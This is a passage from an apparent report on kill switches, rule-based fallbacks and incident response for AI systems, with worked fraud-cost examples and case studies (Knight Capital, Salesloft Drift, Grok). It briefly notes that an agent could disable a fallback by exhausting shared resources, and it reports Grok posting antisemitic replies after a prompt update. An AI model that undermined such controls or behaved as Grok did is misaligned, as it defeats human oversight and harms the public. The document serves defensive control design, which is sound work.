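where α is the risk of allowing a harmful action, β is the risk of failing to allow a useful one, and δ measures how different the two situations look to the monitor, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Suppose a thief with a stolen password looks exactly like the real customer, so δ is 0. A check that lets no more than 5% of such thieves through must then turn away at least 95% of the real customers. The operator can improve this only by collecting more evidence, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

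Simplex is therefore best used to limit a language model's actions. An operator can cap the number of refunds, emails or customer records per hour and prove that the cap holds, even if nobody can prove anything about the model's text.

### A gateway that routes requests

The following pseudocode combines the two controls. The "hold" is the security switch. Alarms and staff can set it, but only named staff can clear it.

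```
on each request r:
    if hold reads "off" and breaker allows a call:
        answer = ask model(r), waiting at most 2 seconds
        breaker records success or failure
        if answer has the right format and hold still reads "off":
            return answer, labelled "model 41"
    answer = apply rules(r)
    return answer, labelled "rules 7"
```

The first line of the test sends requests to the rules whenever the hold is missing or unreadable, since neither counts as "off". This is easy to get backwards. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends that controls fail closed, but the first code sample lets the agent run if the setting is missing. The sample also keeps the switch in an environment variable. A program gets its own copy of these variables when it starts, so changing the original would not stop an agent that is already running. For real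 use, Hemingway suggests a shared database or a dedicated settings service, which would avoid this problem. If the switch fails closed, an outage of this database moves every customer to the rules, so the database has to be at least as reliable as the model.

Staff may set the hold while the model is working on a request, so the gateway checks the hold again after the model answers. If it is set, the gateway discards the answer and the rules handle the request. This works only if the model proposes actions and the gateway carries them out. If an agent has already paid a refund through its own tool, the rules might pay it again unless both use the same refund number. Chatbots that display their answers word by word also need a check while the answer is appearing, and the customer may already have read half of it.

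If the switch happens during a conversation, the menu should keep the customer's login and order number but discard the model's summary of the conversation, which may contain false information. Microsoft suggests a breaker can also save blocked requests and replay them when the component recovers, though after a prompt injection, staff would first have to search those requests for the attack.

**Formats.** The rest of the bank's software should not need changing when the rules take over. The safer design is for both the model and the rules to return a decision, a reason and a source, and to leave the score empty if there isn't one. Suppose the fraud model returns a score from 0 to 1,000 and the payment system holds anything above 800. The rules have no score, and if a programmer makes them return 900 for "hold" and 100 for "approve", those invented numbers could enter reports, credit decisions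 or the training data for the next model. A rule that reads a payment's category may also fail if another AI system assigns the categories and that system fails.

**Labels.** Downstream systems need a source label to tell whether the model or the rules made a decision. Without it, a monitoring tool may report a change in customers' behaviour when only the decision method has changed, and a later model may learn to imitate the emergency rules. Chatbot users should also know when a menu has replaced the model, so that they don't type long explanations it can't use. In Microsoft's example, a web page warns visitors that some information is temporarily unavailable. Fraud scoring is different, because telling cardholders would also tell fraudsters that the bank's defences are weaker.

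Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. For an AI agent, this means that none of its credentials can write to the hold, the rules or the gateway's settings. The gateway and rules should run under a separate account from the agent's, preferably on separate machines. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex's guarantee fails if a fault in the operating system crashes the simple controller or the monitor. An agent that can fill a shared disk or use up a shared server's memory could disable the fallback without permission to change it.

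### Amazon's case against fallback

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud division, explains in Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why the company almost never uses fallbacks. In a 2019 blog post with the same title, he traces the article to a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful".

The objection is that code that runs only in emergencies is hard to test, because engineers cannot easily recreate one. A fault in it may stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. When the code does run, other things are already failing, and its side effects can make the failure worse.

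The article illustrates this with an outage at Amazon's own shop around 2001. The website had started showing delivery times for each product. Its servers got them from local caches, because the database that held them could not handle the traffic. If a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up and took the whole website down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

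Fixed rules are less likely to fail in this way because they need very little computing. The greater risk is that the rules will hold more payments than the model did and overload the staff who review those payments, much as the web servers overloaded the database.

Amazon's preferred alternatives only partly suit a compromised model. One is to make the main system more reliable, which doesn't help once someone is manipulating it. Another is to return an error and let the caller handle it, which for a shop's customers is the same as shutting the service down. A third is to send data to where the software will need it before anything fails. This suits rules well, since they need their own copy of data such as the list of stolen cards anyway.

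### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute malfunction in its trading software on 1 August 2012. The case shows how dangerous dormant code and a hasty reversal can be, although no AI was involved and the code at fault was not a fallback. This account comes from the findings of the US securities regulator, the SEC, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

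Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the flag (an on-off setting) that had activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

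When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

In one attempt to fix the problem while the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well, and the losses grew. Staff could make a similar mistake with an AI system by restoring an old model but leaving the new settings in place. They should therefore test the whole combination before they need to restore it.

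The order also describes missed chances to stop earlier. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic stop. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system early would have been worth far more than diagnosing the problem correctly.

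### Running the rules before an incident

To address its objection, Amazon recommends that a team that really needs a fallback use it in production as often as possible. Both versions should run all the time, and the service might pick at random which answer to use. Amazon calls this failover rather than fallback because neither version is reserved for emergencies.

An operator can begin by running the rules in parallel with the model. The bank's rules process every payment, but only the model's decisions take effect, and staff compare the two sets of decisions. This exposes crashes, missing fields and rules that hold far more payments than their authors expected, without affecting any customer. If the model suddenly approves many payments that the rules would hold, this also warns staff that someone may be manipulating it.

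Parallel running doesn't test what happens after a decision. A message to the customer may fail, or the review team may not know how to release a held payment. To find such faults, the bank can let the rules decide a small share of live payments. If the bank handles a million payments a day and the share is 1%, the rules decide 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one payment in 5,000 then has an 86% chance of appearing within a day. The bank should choose the payments at random, so that fraudsters can't arrange for their payments to be among them.

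A test on 1% of traffic would not have revealed the weakness in Amazon's website, which appeared only when every cache failed together. Finding that kind of weakness takes a drill in which staff set the hold and move all traffic to the rules, first for ten minutes on a quiet night and later during a busy hour. They can measure the time from the order to the model's last answer, try to reach the model by other routes, and count the payments waiting for review. Staff should run at least one drill with the usual incident commander absent and the company's login system unavailable.

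Operators also need to check that a drill has fully ended. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

These measures meet most of Amazon's objection. They expose faults in the rules and the gateway during normal operation, while the people who wrote the code still remember it, and drills show whether the service can carry the full load. However, the bank can't fully follow Amazon's advice. Amazon wants both versions to be equally valid, but the bank's rules are cruder than its model, so sending them half the traffic would worsen the service every day for the sake of safety in a rare incident.

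Rehearsals with honest customers also don't show how fraudsters will probe the rules for their limits. The bank can ask its own testers to try this in a drill, but they may not think of what a real attacker would do. Using the rules every day helps fraudsters a little, because some of their payments will fall into the 1% and reveal the limits. This makes the daily cap on each card more important.

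## What does running on rules cost the service?

Fixed rules usually let more fraud through than a good model and delay more honest customers. A bank's playbook should therefore state how long the service may run on rules and how much its performance may decline. Those limits also help the incident commander judge whether an alarm justifies switching to rules.

### How long, and how bad

Continuity planners, who prepare organisations to keep working through a disruption, use a few standard measures. The right-hand column gives invented values for a bank's fraud check.

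| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum tolerable downtime | The longest the service can be unavailable before the harm becomes unacceptable | 5 minutes |
| Recovery time objective | The target time for getting the service working again | 10 seconds |
| Minimum service level | The least the service must do while it runs in reduced form | Approve 98% of honest payments and stop 40% of fraud |
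| Recovery point objective | The most recent data the operator is prepared to lose, measured in time | One hour of payment records |

The recovery time objective has to be well below the maximum tolerable downtime, in case the first attempt at recovery fails. A bank with a rule-based fallback needs separate targets for the service and the model, because the rules can restore the fraud check within seconds while the model may be offline for weeks. The playbook should therefore limit how long the bank runs on rules, perhaps to 14 days, after which the bank brings in more reviewers or a second model.

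Poisoning makes the recovery point objective harder to meet because the newest clean copy may be months old, and restoring it would lose far more than an hour of data. After a disk failure, the latest backup is normally the best one to restore.

### What DORA requires

The European Union's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), usually known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers their information systems in general, so it applies to a fraud model much as it does to other software.

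Under Article 11, the European Union requires firms to analyse how a severe disruption would affect their business and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include cyberattack scenarios and switches to backup systems. More detailed EU rules require the tests to check whether critical functions can run on the backup "for a sufficient period of time", which a ten-minute drill would hardly show, and whether normal operation can resume. Plans must also state the conditions for starting and ending them.

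The duty to keep operating can conflict with a decision to disconnect. Under Article 11, firms must keep critical functions going and prioritise resuming their activities, but also start containment "without delay". Article 9 requires networks that staff can sever instantly. Neither article ranks these duties for a firm that cannot meet them all. The conflict is greatest for clearing houses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers. They must restore critical functions within two hours and complete end-of-day payments on time "in all circumstances". Investigators will rarely work out in two hours how someone manipulated a model, so staff may be tempted to reconnect it too soon.

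A fallback eases the conflict because the duty of continuity applies to functions, not to particular models. A bank that checks payments with fixed rules keeps the function going and can leave the model disconnected. But under Article 12, activating a backup must not jeopardise the security of systems or data. The detailed rules also require firms to plan for a critical function whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". Fixed rules that blocked a tenth of all honest payments could well meet that description.

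Operators of power grids and hospitals face a similar conflict even without DORA. Thapa and colleagues point out that these operators must keep their systems running continuously and have little time for testing, whereas AI security research often assumes that someone can evaluate a system offline.

### A worked example

Consider a bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, each for $200. A wrongly blocked payment costs it $5, mostly in phone calls and lost fees. The model catches 80% of fraud and blocks 0.2% of honest payments. The rules catch 50% and block 1%. On a normal day, the losses are:

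| | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 200 ($40,000) | 1,998 ($9,990) | $49,990 |
| Rules | 500 ($100,000) | 9,990 ($49,950) | $149,950 |

An unnecessary switch to the rules therefore costs $99,960 a day, or about $4,200 an hour.

Now suppose fraudsters find a way past the model and commit 3,000 more frauds a day. The model catches none of these extra frauds, and the rules catch half.

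| Response | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the model | 3,200 | 1,998 | $649,990 |
| Switch to the rules | 2,000 | 9,990 | $449,950 |
| Approve everything | 4,000 | 0 | $800,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 | $4,995,000 |

Switching to the fixed rules saves the bank about $200,000 a day. Blocking every payment costs over six times as much as approving every payment, because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by about 250 to 1.

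Each extra fraud costs $200 with the model and $100 on average with the rules. The rules therefore make up for their higher everyday cost once there are about 1,000 extra frauds a day. If the bank is unsure whether the attack is real, switching is worthwhile when

p × N × $100 > $99,960

where p is the probability that the alarm is real and N the number of extra frauds a day if it is. With 3,000 extra frauds, p has to be above about one-third. With 10,000, it only has to be above 10%, though even that rules out an alert as unreliable as the chatbot detector's, which was right 8% of the time.

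### What the result depends on

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Extra frauds a day at which rules win | Probability needed at 3,000 extra frauds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 33% |
| The average fraud is $400 | 800 | 27% |
| A wrongly blocked payment costs $10 | 1,400 | 47% |
| A wrongly blocked payment costs $20 | 2,200 | 73% |
| The model still catches a quarter of the extra fraud | 2,000 | 67% |
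| The rules catch only a quarter of the extra fraud | 2,000 | 67% |
| The rules catch only a tenth of the extra fraud | 5,000 | Rules lose even if the attack is certain |

If a wrongly blocked payment costs more than about $30, falling back to the rules is the worse choice at 3,000 extra frauds, even when the attack is certain. The example's figure of $5 is probably too low. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of Brazil's instant payment system Pix, uses an assumed cost of 50 reais plus 2% of the amount, which is about 58 reais, or roughly $10, on an average transfer. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) weights wrongly declined payments heavily because losing a customer's future business can cost more than a single fraud.

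Counting each missed fraud as a total loss is more realistic, at least for instant payments. In 2025, the Brazilian central bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the contested money in fraud claims that banks accepted.

The assumption that rules catch half of an unfamiliar fraud is close to a guess. *SAT-BO* (2025), which describes a company whose live checks still rely mainly on rules, notes that staff typically write new rules only after a fraud has exposed a gap. A cap on amounts may still limit a new kind of fraud, but a rule written for an earlier fraud probably won't. Past results can also overstate how well rules will work. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) used synthetic data with shifting conditions to compare sets of rules chosen on measured performance with sets that also had to pass a statistical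 guarantee. With the guarantee, the share of deployed sets that later missed their promised minimum was 29 percentage points lower, but the share of cases that produced a set to deploy was also 32 points lower.

The biggest simplification in this example is that the bank has to choose between the model and the rules. At the payments company Ant International, rules and blacklists check a payment before a model scores it, according to *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the invented bank blocked every payment that either the model or the rules flagged, and the two made their mistakes independently, it would lose about $380,000 on the day of the attack, $70,000 less than with the rules alone. Even if their mistakes overlapped in the least favourable way, the loss would stay just below $400,000.

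Adding the rules on a normal day costs about $30,000, so a 10% chance of a real attack is enough to justify it. Adding rules is therefore better than disconnecting a fraud model that criminals have only learned to evade. Disconnecting the model makes sense when the model itself does harm, for example because an attacker has poisoned it to refuse honest payments or because someone is using its answers to copy it.

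### How much worse are rules in practice?

The Singaporean bank OCBC replaced rules with a learned model for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The old rules set limits on single features, such as how fast money moved through an account, much as a simple fallback would. The model combined 280 features. For both systems, analysts reviewed the alerts and recorded which accounts were mules.

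| | Rules | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Implied number of mules found | about 129 | about 269 |
| Implied number of false alarms | about 82 | about 33 |

Going back to the rules would apparently halve the number of mules OCBC finds and more than double its false alarms. However, the evidence is limited to one bank and one month of live use of the whole system, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the two systems side by side on randomly divided accounts. Nobody knows how many mules either system missed. The alert count also fits poorly with the paper's statement that analysts reviewed 100 of the model's cases a week.

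Rules also caught less than learned models in other fields. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) tested a model that looks for customers misusing a security product. On past incidents, the model caught 35 percentage points more of the known abuse than the existing rules (95% confidence interval: 15 to 56 points). It also sent investigators 30% fewer leads a month. In an extreme case from *SR-Fraud* (2026), an automatic search for rules in raw payment data produced a set that fired on only 15 transactions and stopped 48 percentage points less fraud by value than a learned model. Rules written by experienced staff should do better.

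Learned models can be much weaker than the one in the worked example. The model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest payments, close to the example's 0.2%, but caught only 28% of fraud. A bank with such a model would give up less fraud detection by switching to rules, though its rules might also perform worse on the same payments.

Hospitals offer stronger evidence, because researchers can calculate both kinds of score for the same patients. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and a nurse can work it out by hand. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with other scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites in one US hospital group. They checked which scores gave warning before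 a patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care, which happened in 16,693 of the stays. These are the results at the thresholds for moderate risk:

| Score | Type | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eCART | Learned model | 73,761 (20%) | 13,989 (84%) |
| NEWS | Fixed points | 115,301 (32%) | 14,055 (84%) |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 121,471 (33%) | 13,685 (82%) |
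| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 76,287 (21%) | 11,805 (71%) |

A hospital that fell back from eCART to NEWS at this threshold would catch about as many deteriorating patients, but staff would receive alerts for 56% more patients. At the high-risk threshold, it would miss 1,473 more deteriorations. A hospital that fell back from the Epic index to NEWS would catch slightly more deteriorations with fewer alerts. An operator should therefore compare its own model and rules, since switching may harm the service less than expected or even improve it.

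Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, found a similar gap across 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals. The two scores were about equally sensitive, but 9.0% of eCART's moderate-risk warnings preceded a deterioration, compared with 5.4% for NEWS. That is about 11 warnings for each correct one with eCART and about 19 with NEWS. Churpek and Edelson helped to develop eCART, so a comparison by an independent group would be more convincing. NEWS is also an established score that many hospitals have used, and rules that a bank wrote in a week for emergencies might compare much less well with its model.

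### Queues, customers and trust

The hospital studies compare scores on past records, so they do not show how staff would cope with a sudden 56% rise in patients with alerts. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) says that false alarms from NEWS2, the current version of the score, already contribute to alert fatigue.

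In payments, an overloaded review queue can cancel out the benefit of the rules. Brazilian banks may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In *PixSim*, a transfer that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. With one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired unreviewed. Zeimarani and colleagues cut this to 2%, with no extra working time, by matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrived. They also found that a fixed rule that blocked some suspicious payments outright did better than one that took account of the queue, but lost this advantage when they halved the team. These results are simulated and rest on several assumptions, so the direction of the staffing effect is more reliable than its size.

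The invented bank would have the same problem if its staff reviewed suspicious payments instead of blocking them automatically. The model flags about 2,800 payments on a normal day, but the rules flag about 12,000 during the attack. If staff can review only 2,800 and the rest go through, they check fewer than a quarter of the flagged payments and stop about 470 of the 4,000 frauds. The bank then loses about $707,000 to fraud, compared with $640,000 if it had kept the compromised model. It can reduce the loss by reviewing the largest payments first and by training staff from other teams to help.

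The average rate of wrongly blocked payments also doesn't show which customers are affected. The rules block 1% of honest payments overall, but a rule about new devices mostly affects people who have just replaced a phone. If all the wrongly blocked payments belonged to 10% of customers, that group would have 10% of its payments blocked. Someone in the group who made two payments a day would have one refused every five days.

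Models also affect some groups more than others. Customer age was the most influential feature in OCBC's model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model flagged older customers disproportionately often. Fixed rules that ignore age would remove that direct influence, though they could still disadvantage older people in other ways. In the 21-hospital study, the switch to NEWS would matter most for young adults. The chance that the score ranks a deteriorating patient above a stable one would fall from 86% with eCART to 77% with NEWS for patients aged 18 to 33, and from 83% to 78% for those aged 79 and over. An operator can check for such differences in advance by running its rules on past cases and comparing the results by group.

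Customers who lose trust may leave, which can cost the bank more than the blocked payment. If 2% of wrongly blocked customers closed their accounts, and each would have brought in $300 in future profit, the average cost of a wrongly blocked payment would rise by $6, from $5 to $11. The probability needed to justify switching would rise from 33% to about 49%.

### Attackers who force a fallback

An attacker who knows the rules are weaker than the model may raise a false alarm to make the bank switch to them. Suppose a gang has 5,000 stolen cards and tries one $200 payment on each. With the model running, about 1,000 payments succeed and the gang takes $200,000. With the rules, about 2,500 succeed, and all 5,000 might if the payments stay below every limit. The gang could therefore make more money by first sending thousands of crude, obvious attacks, and using the cards only after the bank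 disconnects the model.

*Security in biometric systems* (2020) describes a physical version of this tactic, in which an attacker disables a face or fingerprint scanner so that a security guard has to take over, because the guard may be easier to fool. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) examines models that hand over to a fallback when a check finds their answer unreliable. If the fallback preserves the quality of the answers but is expensive, as human reviewers are, the average cost of a request is

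c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback

where a is the share of requests that go to the fallback. An attacker who can repeatedly trigger the handover raises a, and can keep doing so until the fallback is overloaded.

False alarms also wear down the people who judge them. *RADAMS* (2021) studies feint attacks, which take fewer resources to launch than real ones and use up operators' attention. In its example, an attacker deliberately enters wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" adversary, who may keep setting off alarms until administrators turn them off or ignore them. The bank cannot solve this problem just by demanding more evidence before every switch to fixed rules, because that would help an attacker who wants a manipulated model to stay connected.

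The most effective defence for a fraud model is to leave it running and add the rules. The gang then gains nothing from triggering a false alarm, because each of its payments still has to pass the model, but it can still make the bank block more legitimate payments. This defence doesn't work for an agent that is leaking data or paying refunds to strangers, because staff have to disconnect it.

Staff can also make alarms harder to fake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that faking a signal to set off an automatic mechanism may require forging an authenticated message, while hiding a signal may only require jamming it. The bank can require each alert to carry a digital signature from the monitor that sent it. Signatures do not stop feints, because a monitor that detects a crude attack will send a genuine alert.

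Basing the switch to fixed rules on harm that has occurred, rather than on the number of attempts, helps guard against feints. Ten thousand failed prompt injections take little effort to send and show only that someone is trying. An improper refund is much harder to fake, because the attacker has to get past the controls to cause it. But if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the operator cannot wait for one before switching.

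The attacker has less to exploit if the bank moves only the suspicious accounts to the rules. If those accounts make 1% of all payments, an unnecessary switch costs about $1,000 a day instead of $100,000. The bank should also lower the spending limits on those accounts, in case the gang planned to use them for the theft.

For the first few hours after a full switch, the bank should assume that an attacker may have wanted it. Staff can look for payments that cluster just below the rules' limits. They can also run an isolated copy of the fraud model on the same payments, with no power to approve or block them. If the copy flags far more payments than the day before, and the rules are approving most of them, an attacker may have set off the alarm to force the switch.

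## What happened when organisations disconnected AI systems?

The invented bank's losses depend on assumed numbers. For real incidents, most public information comes from the press. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted thousands of news reports from three collections of AI incidents by how people and organisations responded. Among the reports that mentioned any response, between 19.5% and 25.2%, depending on the collection, described somebody restricting or withdrawing an AI system.

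### Counting responses in the news

The study began with 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository, and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Each entry was represented by one news article, so heavily reported incidents did not count for more. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions taken after the incident, as reported in each article, then gave each list up to five of 32 labels. It found no response in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. A formatting error removed nine more, leaving 6,893.

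| Reported response | Share of classified reports, by collection |
| --- | --- |
| A court, the police or a regulator acts | 33.5–44.6% |
| Somebody investigates the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Somebody restricts or withdraws the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Somebody pays compensation or restricts sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| The organisation denies responsibility or avoids the issue | 3.3–4.4% |

Restrictions make up roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. This figure is approximate, partly because the same incident can appear in more than one collection.

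Many of these restrictions were much milder than a disconnection. In one example from the study, OpenAI decided to change how ChatGPT answers personal questions and to remind users to take breaks. A much stronger restriction came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access that spring after correcting several of the violations the authority identified.

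The count also depends on who reads the reports. Two people labelled 300 of the reports without seeing the model's answers. One marked 39 as describing a restriction on a system or feature, the other marked 56, and the model marked 50. All three had the names of the labels but not their definitions, which probably explains some of the difference.

The study's own case histories include both missing and wrongly applied labels. The model did not label it as a restriction when the publisher of the news site CNET paused AI-written articles after readers found mistakes in them. It did apply the label to a complaint about ChatGPT, because the same article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news-summary tool.

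Reporting bias is a bigger problem. Lawsuits and fines are public, but an engineer who disables a tool overnight rarely makes the news. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore describe their figures as shares of publicly documented responses. The bias could make restrictions look rarer than they are. It could also make them look more common, because serious incidents are more likely both to reach the press and to end in a withdrawal. The articles also mix actions that organisations took with actions they only announced.

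The study did not measure whether the restrictions worked, and none of its 32 labels covers what did the system's job in the meantime. Only individual cases can show that, and a few organisations have described theirs in enough detail.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Companies use Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, to talk to visitors on their websites. Drift held tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts at other services, including the customer database Salesforce. An intruder stole those tokens and used them to copy customers' data. The published findings contain no sign that anyone manipulated the chatbot itself. The case is useful because many AI products hold the same kind of access, and staff have to revoke it when something goes wrong.

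Most of these dates come from notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, according to the later investigation |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| By 23 August | Salesloft detects a problem and revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce the same day |
| 28 August | Investigators report that the intruder also misused tokens for Google Workspace |
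| 2 September | Salesloft announces that it will take Drift offline |
| 5 September | Drift goes offline at 6 a.m. Eastern time |
| 16 September | The chatbot and its reports return |

Salesloft acted within a day of noticing the problem, but the intruder had been inside its systems for more than four months and had spent about ten days copying data. The intruder was mainly looking for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys that customers had typed into support cases. Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate those credentials, so each customer had to find and replace its own.

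Salesloft's first disconnection was also too narrow. It revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce and asked customers to log in again to restore them. It told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them. Mandiant, the incident response company Salesloft had hired, then found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email product. *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, advice to clients from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's link to Google Workspace. The firm advised treating every Drift integration as potentially compromised.

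Salesforce also disconnected Drift from its database, the messaging service Slack and the marketing tool Pardot, and later disconnected Salesloft's other products.

Salesloft managed some tokens centrally and could cancel them by replacing the keys behind them. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own keys, which only they could revoke. Several customers acted without waiting for instructions. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, heard of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and began checking which of its suppliers used the product. The software company Dynatrace also disabled Drift, and its investigation found that the intruder had reached only its Salesforce data.

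Salesloft took the whole Drift product offline about four weeks after the data theft began. It gave customers three days' notice, based on the announcement date in Mitchell (2025), *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline*. That would be far too slow for an attack in progress, but Salesloft had already revoked the tokens and saw no sign of continuing malicious activity. It may have been too confident, because Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. The summary does not date each activity, so the last of them may have been only failed attempts.

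Nothing replaced Drift while it was offline. The chatbot disappeared from customers' websites because the usual code no longer loaded it. A plain contact form could have collected visitors' names and questions, but each website's owner would have had to provide it. Salesloft could not safely have offered one from the same servers, since the intruder had accessed them.

Drift's core functions came back after 11 days, and its connections to other services came back gradually after that. Pingoru's *Salesloft incident* (2025), a copy of Salesloft's status page, shows that the entry for the outage, which was classed as "minor", stayed open for almost 71 days, until 14 November.

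### Salesloft's other products

As a precaution, Salesforce also cut its link to Salesloft's main platform, which sales staff use to plan calls and emails. Mandiant later found no evidence that the intruder had done more than look around that part of Salesloft's systems. Because Salesloft also owned Drift, customers of the main platform lost part of a product that was probably sound.

The platform kept running in a reduced form:

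| Still worked | Stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Calls, emails and meeting bookings | Recording this activity in Salesforce |
| Contacts already copied from Salesforce | Updates to those contacts from Salesforce |
| Adding contacts by hand or from a file | Importing contacts from Salesforce |
| AI agents that research customers and draft emails | Sales forecasts, and automatic rules that depend on Salesforce updates |

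Salesloft published instructions for importing contacts from a file while the link was down. This was the closest of these cases to a working fallback, though it relied on stored data and manual work instead of fixed rules.

The AI agents kept working from the last data they had received. This was convenient but carried some risk, because an agent drafting an email would have no record that the customer had cancelled an order the day before. An operator that lets AI run on old data should at least show staff how old the data is, and might reasonably require approval before the agent sends anything.

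On 31 August, Salesloft was already advising customers how to manage without the link. Dynatrace had heard by 7 September that the links were working again, so the outage had lasted at least a week. The two systems had collected different records in the meantime, and Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile them before turning the link back on.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting from users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code supplying Grok's instructions, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. A change to live software had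 also reactivated something obsolete at Knight Capital.

The faulty update was live for 16 hours, so staff must have disabled the chatbot at around 3 p.m. on 8 July. They had noticed the harmful replies that morning, at least three hours earlier.

xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which part produces a behaviour. They traced the problem to three passages in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered hateful posts with hateful replies. The last called for engaging, human-like replies.

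These experiments explained the fault, but staff could have contained it without them by restoring the previous day's instructions, which would have removed all three passages at once. A rollback is an obvious step when trouble starts within hours of an update, although xAI's account suggests that staff connected the trouble to the update only later.

They could also have paused the replies sooner. An unnecessary pause would have done little harm because nobody depends on Grok's public replies for an essential service, whereas each hateful post could reach a large audience within minutes. Even weak evidence would therefore have justified a pause, by the same reasoning used earlier for alerts. xAI's managers might have worried more about the damage to the company's reputation, but a short silence is surely less embarrassing than what Grok was posting.

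It is not entirely clear whether Grok malfunctioned or was manipulated. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that some users had steered it on purpose. xAI later blamed the update, which had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts. Both explanations can be true, and the first step in responding is the same either way.

On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). Deleting a post does not remove screenshots people have already taken.

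No other system replied in Grok's place while its replies were paused. xAI published its explanation late on Friday, 11 July, and Grok was answering users again by the time Engadget reported the explanation. By then, xAI had removed the old code and reorganised the system around it. The company also said it was publishing Grok's new system prompt, which lets outsiders check the instructions for similar passages.

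### Anthropic's internal tests, 2026

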